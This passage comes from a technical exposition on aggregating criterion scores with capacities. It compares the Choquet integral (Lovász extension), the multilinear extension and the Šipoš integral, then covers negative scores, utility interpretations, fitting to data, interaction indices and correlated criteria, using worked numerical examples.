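- Lower every score in T to m and every other score to a. The result is the corner for T, multiplied by m − a and shifted up by a. Its mark is (m − a) · 1 + a = m, so the original mark is at least m.
- Take a criterion k in T with score m, and raise all other scores to b. The result is the corner for N ∖ {k}, multiplied by b − m and shifted up by m. That corner has worth 0, because k is missing, so the mark is m, and the original mark is at most m.

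The mark is therefore the minimum over T, as in L.

### Scores below the neutral level

Marichal's conditions also cover negative scores, for which the formula is still dividends times minima. Couceiro and Marichal write it in two parts. Let x⁺ be the vector of scores with every negative score replaced by 0, and let x⁻ list the sizes of the negative scores, with 0 elsewhere. Then

L(x) = L(x⁺) − L*(x⁻),

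where L* uses the dual capacity, which gives S the weight 1 − v(N ∖ S).

In the example, the dual capacity gives each criterion a weight of 0.1. If the second score is neutral, raising the first from 0 to 1 adds 0.9 to the mark, but raising it from −1 to 0 adds only 0.1. Grabisch and colleagues object to this because a criterion's scale measures how attractive an option is when everything else is neutral, so equal steps on it should have equal effects.

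They therefore prefer the Šipoš integral, also called the symmetric Choquet integral, which uses the original capacity for both parts:

Š(x) = L(x⁺) − L(x⁻).

Both steps then add 0.9, and reversing the sign of every score reverses the sign of the mark. Of the formulas compared, including a symmetric version of F, only the Šipoš integral meets all the requirements.

| Scores | Choquet integral | Šipoš integral |
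|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 | 0 |

Unlike the Choquet integral, the Šipoš integral is not invariant to a change of zero. Adding 0.5 to both scores turns (0.5, −0.5) into (1, 0), which raises the Choquet integral by 0.5 but the Šipoš integral by 0.9. This dependence on zero makes sense if zero separates gains from losses. It would be a defect for exam marks, where an examiner could just as well count from 0 as from 10.

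The Šipoš integral treats flaws as substitutes whenever it treats strengths as substitutes, so in this example it also makes two flaws barely worse than one. An evaluator may not want flaws to combine this way. Grabisch and colleagues show that using a separate capacity for negative scores, as in cumulative prospect theory, also meets their requirements if that capacity gives each criterion on its own the same weight as the first capacity does. With two criteria, this condition makes the two capacities identical, but with three or more the evaluator can decide separately how flaws combine.

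### When the scores are utilities

All these requirements assume that the criteria share a common scale. L needs one because it ranks an option's scores against each other before weighting them. Pelegrina, Duarte and colleagues (2020) point out in *The multilinear model in multicriteria decision making* that F does not need one. If we stretch or shift the scale of one criterion, the marks are still linear in each score, so a formula of the same kind with new coefficients reproduces them.

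Keeney and Raiffa's scores come from choices between gambles. A level on criterion 1 scores 0.5 if the person considers it as good as a coin toss between the worst and best levels of that criterion, with the other criteria fixed. Under their condition of mutual utility independence, such choices don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. The overall utility is then linear in each score separately, so it is F by Owen's uniqueness theorem.

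On this scale, the correct mark for (0.5, 0.5) is 0.7. We can replace each score with a separate fair coin toss without changing the option's value. The option is then good on neither criterion, only the first, only the second, or both, each with probability 1/4, so its expected utility is (0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1)/4 = 0.7. L gives 0.5, which would be the expected utility if a single coin toss decided both scores.

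The objections about scale also no longer apply. The worst level scores 0 and the best scores 1, so no score can exceed 1, and halving every score describes different options rather than the same options in a new unit. The weak point is the independence condition, which fails if, for example, poor health makes someone more cautious about gambles on income. F is then the wrong formula for combining health and income.

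The scores can also be probabilities. If a project meets each target with a known probability, independently of the others, F is the project's expected value.

Another advantage of F is that its trade-offs change smoothly. In the example, with the second score fixed at 0.5, raising the first by 0.01 adds 0.001 to L if the first starts just below 0.5 and 0.009 if it starts just above. The same increase adds 0.005 to F in both cases. When scores are imprecise and nearly equal, L's trade-off between criteria depends on which score happens to be slightly higher.

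### Fitting the formulas to data

A capacity on n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 free values, too many to ask for directly when n is large, so analysts often estimate them from examples. Pelegrina and colleagues tested how many examples each formula needs. They drew random capacities and random scores for three, four and five criteria, then tried to recover each capacity from the overall marks by least squares, averaging over 1,000 simulations. F needed about 8, 16 and 32 examples respectively. L needed more, because each overall mark under L depends only on the values of the nested groups produced by ranking that example's scores, while a mark under F depends on all the values.

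They also used ratings of mental workload from 143 people, who had scored a task on six sources of load, such as time pressure and frustration, and then given an overall rating from 0 to 100. They compared F with a weighted mean:

| Formula | Free parameters | Sum of squared errors | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 5 | 1.4290 | 10.0 |
| F with pairwise interactions only | 20 | 1.0901 | 8.7 |
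| F with any interactions | 62 | 0.9966 | 8.3 |

The last row partly reflects overfitting. Pelegrina and colleagues fitted the formulas to the ratings of 100 people and predicted those of the other 43, repeating this over 1,001 random splits. The unrestricted version had the lowest error on the 100 people used for fitting, but the pairwise version and a version that penalized interactions among three or more criteria both predicted the other 43 people's ratings better.

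These results are evidence that the sources of load interact, but they don't favour F over L, because the study did not fit L to the workload data. The simulations measured how easy each formula is to estimate, not how well it describes people's judgements.

Asking a decision maker when two options are equally good could distinguish the two formulas. In the example with weights of 0.9, an option that is neutral on the second criterion needs a first score of 0.56 under L, or 0.78 under F, to match an option that scores 0.5 on both.

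Both extensions can express a preference for balanced options, so such a preference does not help to choose between them. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2023) note in *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria* that no weighted mean can rank (0.5, 0.5) above both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each criterion alone is worth 0.3 and the two together are worth 1, the balanced option gets 0.4 from F and 0.5 from L, and the other two options get 0.3 from both.

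Herin and colleagues learn either formula from pairs of options where a person prefers one to the other. Their method looks for dividends that give the preferred option the higher mark by some margin, and it penalises each dividend for two or more criteria in proportion to its size. It solves a series of least-squares problems in which small dividends receive ever heavier penalties, so most of them shrink towards 0. Switching from F to L only requires replacing products with minima. Each problem has an equivalent form whose size depends on the number of examples instead of the number of groups, so the method can handle more than 20 criteria. Unlike a model limited to pairs of criteria, it can find a bonus for doing well on every criterion.

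### An interaction index for each extension

A table of 62 fitted values is hard to interpret, and single dividends can mislead. Marichal and Mathonet give an example with four criteria in which

L = 0.3 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + min(x₁, x₂) + min(x₁, x₃) + min(x₂, x₃)) − 0.84 · min(x₁, x₂, x₃) + 0.04 · min(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄).

Criteria 1 and 2 are strong substitutes whenever an option is also good on criterion 3, even though their dividend of 0.3 suggests that they are complements. Any two of the first three criteria are already worth 0.9, and the remaining one adds only 0.06.

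An interaction index combines such cases into one number. To measure the interaction within a group S, Marichal and Mathonet find the best least-squares approximation of the original formula that uses only groups of at most |S| criteria. The index is the coefficient of S in this approximation. For criteria 1 and 2 in the example, it is −0.109, so they are substitutes on average.

The approximation of L uses minima and gives the index that Marichal and Mathonet introduced. The approximation of F uses products and gives the Banzhaf interaction index, the mixed derivative of F at the centre of the cube. Marichal and Mathonet (2009), in *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube*, show that fitting F over the whole cube gives the same index as fitting it only at the corners.

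Each index is a weighted sum of the dividends of all groups that contain S. The weights for single criteria and pairs are as follows, with those of the Shapley interaction index for comparison:

| Index | One criterion: weight on a group of 2, 3, 4 | Pair: weight on a group of 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf (from F) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Least squares (from L) | 1/2, 3/10, 1/5 | 1, 1/2, 2/7 |
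| Shapley | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |

In the three-player glove game, the index from L is (0.7, 0.2, 0.2), between the Banzhaf value (0.75, 0.25, 0.25) and the Shapley value (0.67, 0.17, 0.17).

The least-squares index of criterion i is the coefficient of xᵢ in a linear regression of the overall mark on the scores, when the scores are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. It also equals the average slope of the formula in xᵢ, weighted by 6xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which gives the middle of the scale the most weight. For the Lovász extension L, this index differs from the Shapley value, which is the equally weighted average slope, because the slope of L in xᵢ depends on xᵢ. The multilinear extension F is linear in each score, so its slope in xᵢ doesn't depend on xᵢ and both averages give the Banzhaf value.

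Marichal describes a similar interpretation of the Shapley interaction index for a larger group S, as the average interaction under L when the scores in S are set to 0 or 1 and the rest are drawn at random. L therefore leads to two reasonable indices, and the choice between them depends on whether one cares about ordinary differences in scores or moves from one end of the scale to the other.

### Correlated criteria

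The Banzhaf interaction index also shows how much each group of criteria contributes to differences between options. F is the sum, over all groups T, of T's index times the product of xᵢ − 1/2 over the criteria i in T. If the scores are independent and uniform, each factor has mean 0 and variance 1/12. A group with index I therefore contributes I²/12^|T| to the variance of the marks.

Pelegrina, Duarte and colleagues (2020), in *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices*, use this result to correct for correlated criteria. Good students of mathematics are often good at physics too, so an average of three subjects may reward the same ability twice. The last column of the table gives L for the same capacity as F, in which each subject has weight 1/3, mathematics and physics together have only 2/5, and either of them with literature has 2/3:

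| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Mean | F | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Student 1 has the highest mean, but both extensions put student 3 first. Here the capacity affects the ranking more than the choice of extension does.

To choose a capacity without asking anyone for judgements, Pelegrina and colleagues simulated 5,000 options on three criteria, with a correlation of 0.68 between the first two. With equal weights and no interaction, the variance associated with criterion 1 was 0.0263, compared with 0.0091 for criterion 3, because criterion 1 also carries information about criterion 2. They adjusted the weights of the pairs until all three criteria had the same variance, about 0.0173. This reduced the joint weight of the first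 two criteria from 0.67 to 0.42. Student 3 still ranks first with the adjusted capacity, but student 1 drops to last.

Equal influence is not always fair, since an engineering school may have good reasons to count mathematics and physics separately. The method also makes the capacity depend on who applies, so a student's mark can change when other students join the pool. Grabisch and colleagues prefer to choose criteria that aren't strongly correlated, because evaluators can't sensibly judge an option that is good on one criterion and neutral on the other if no such option could exist.
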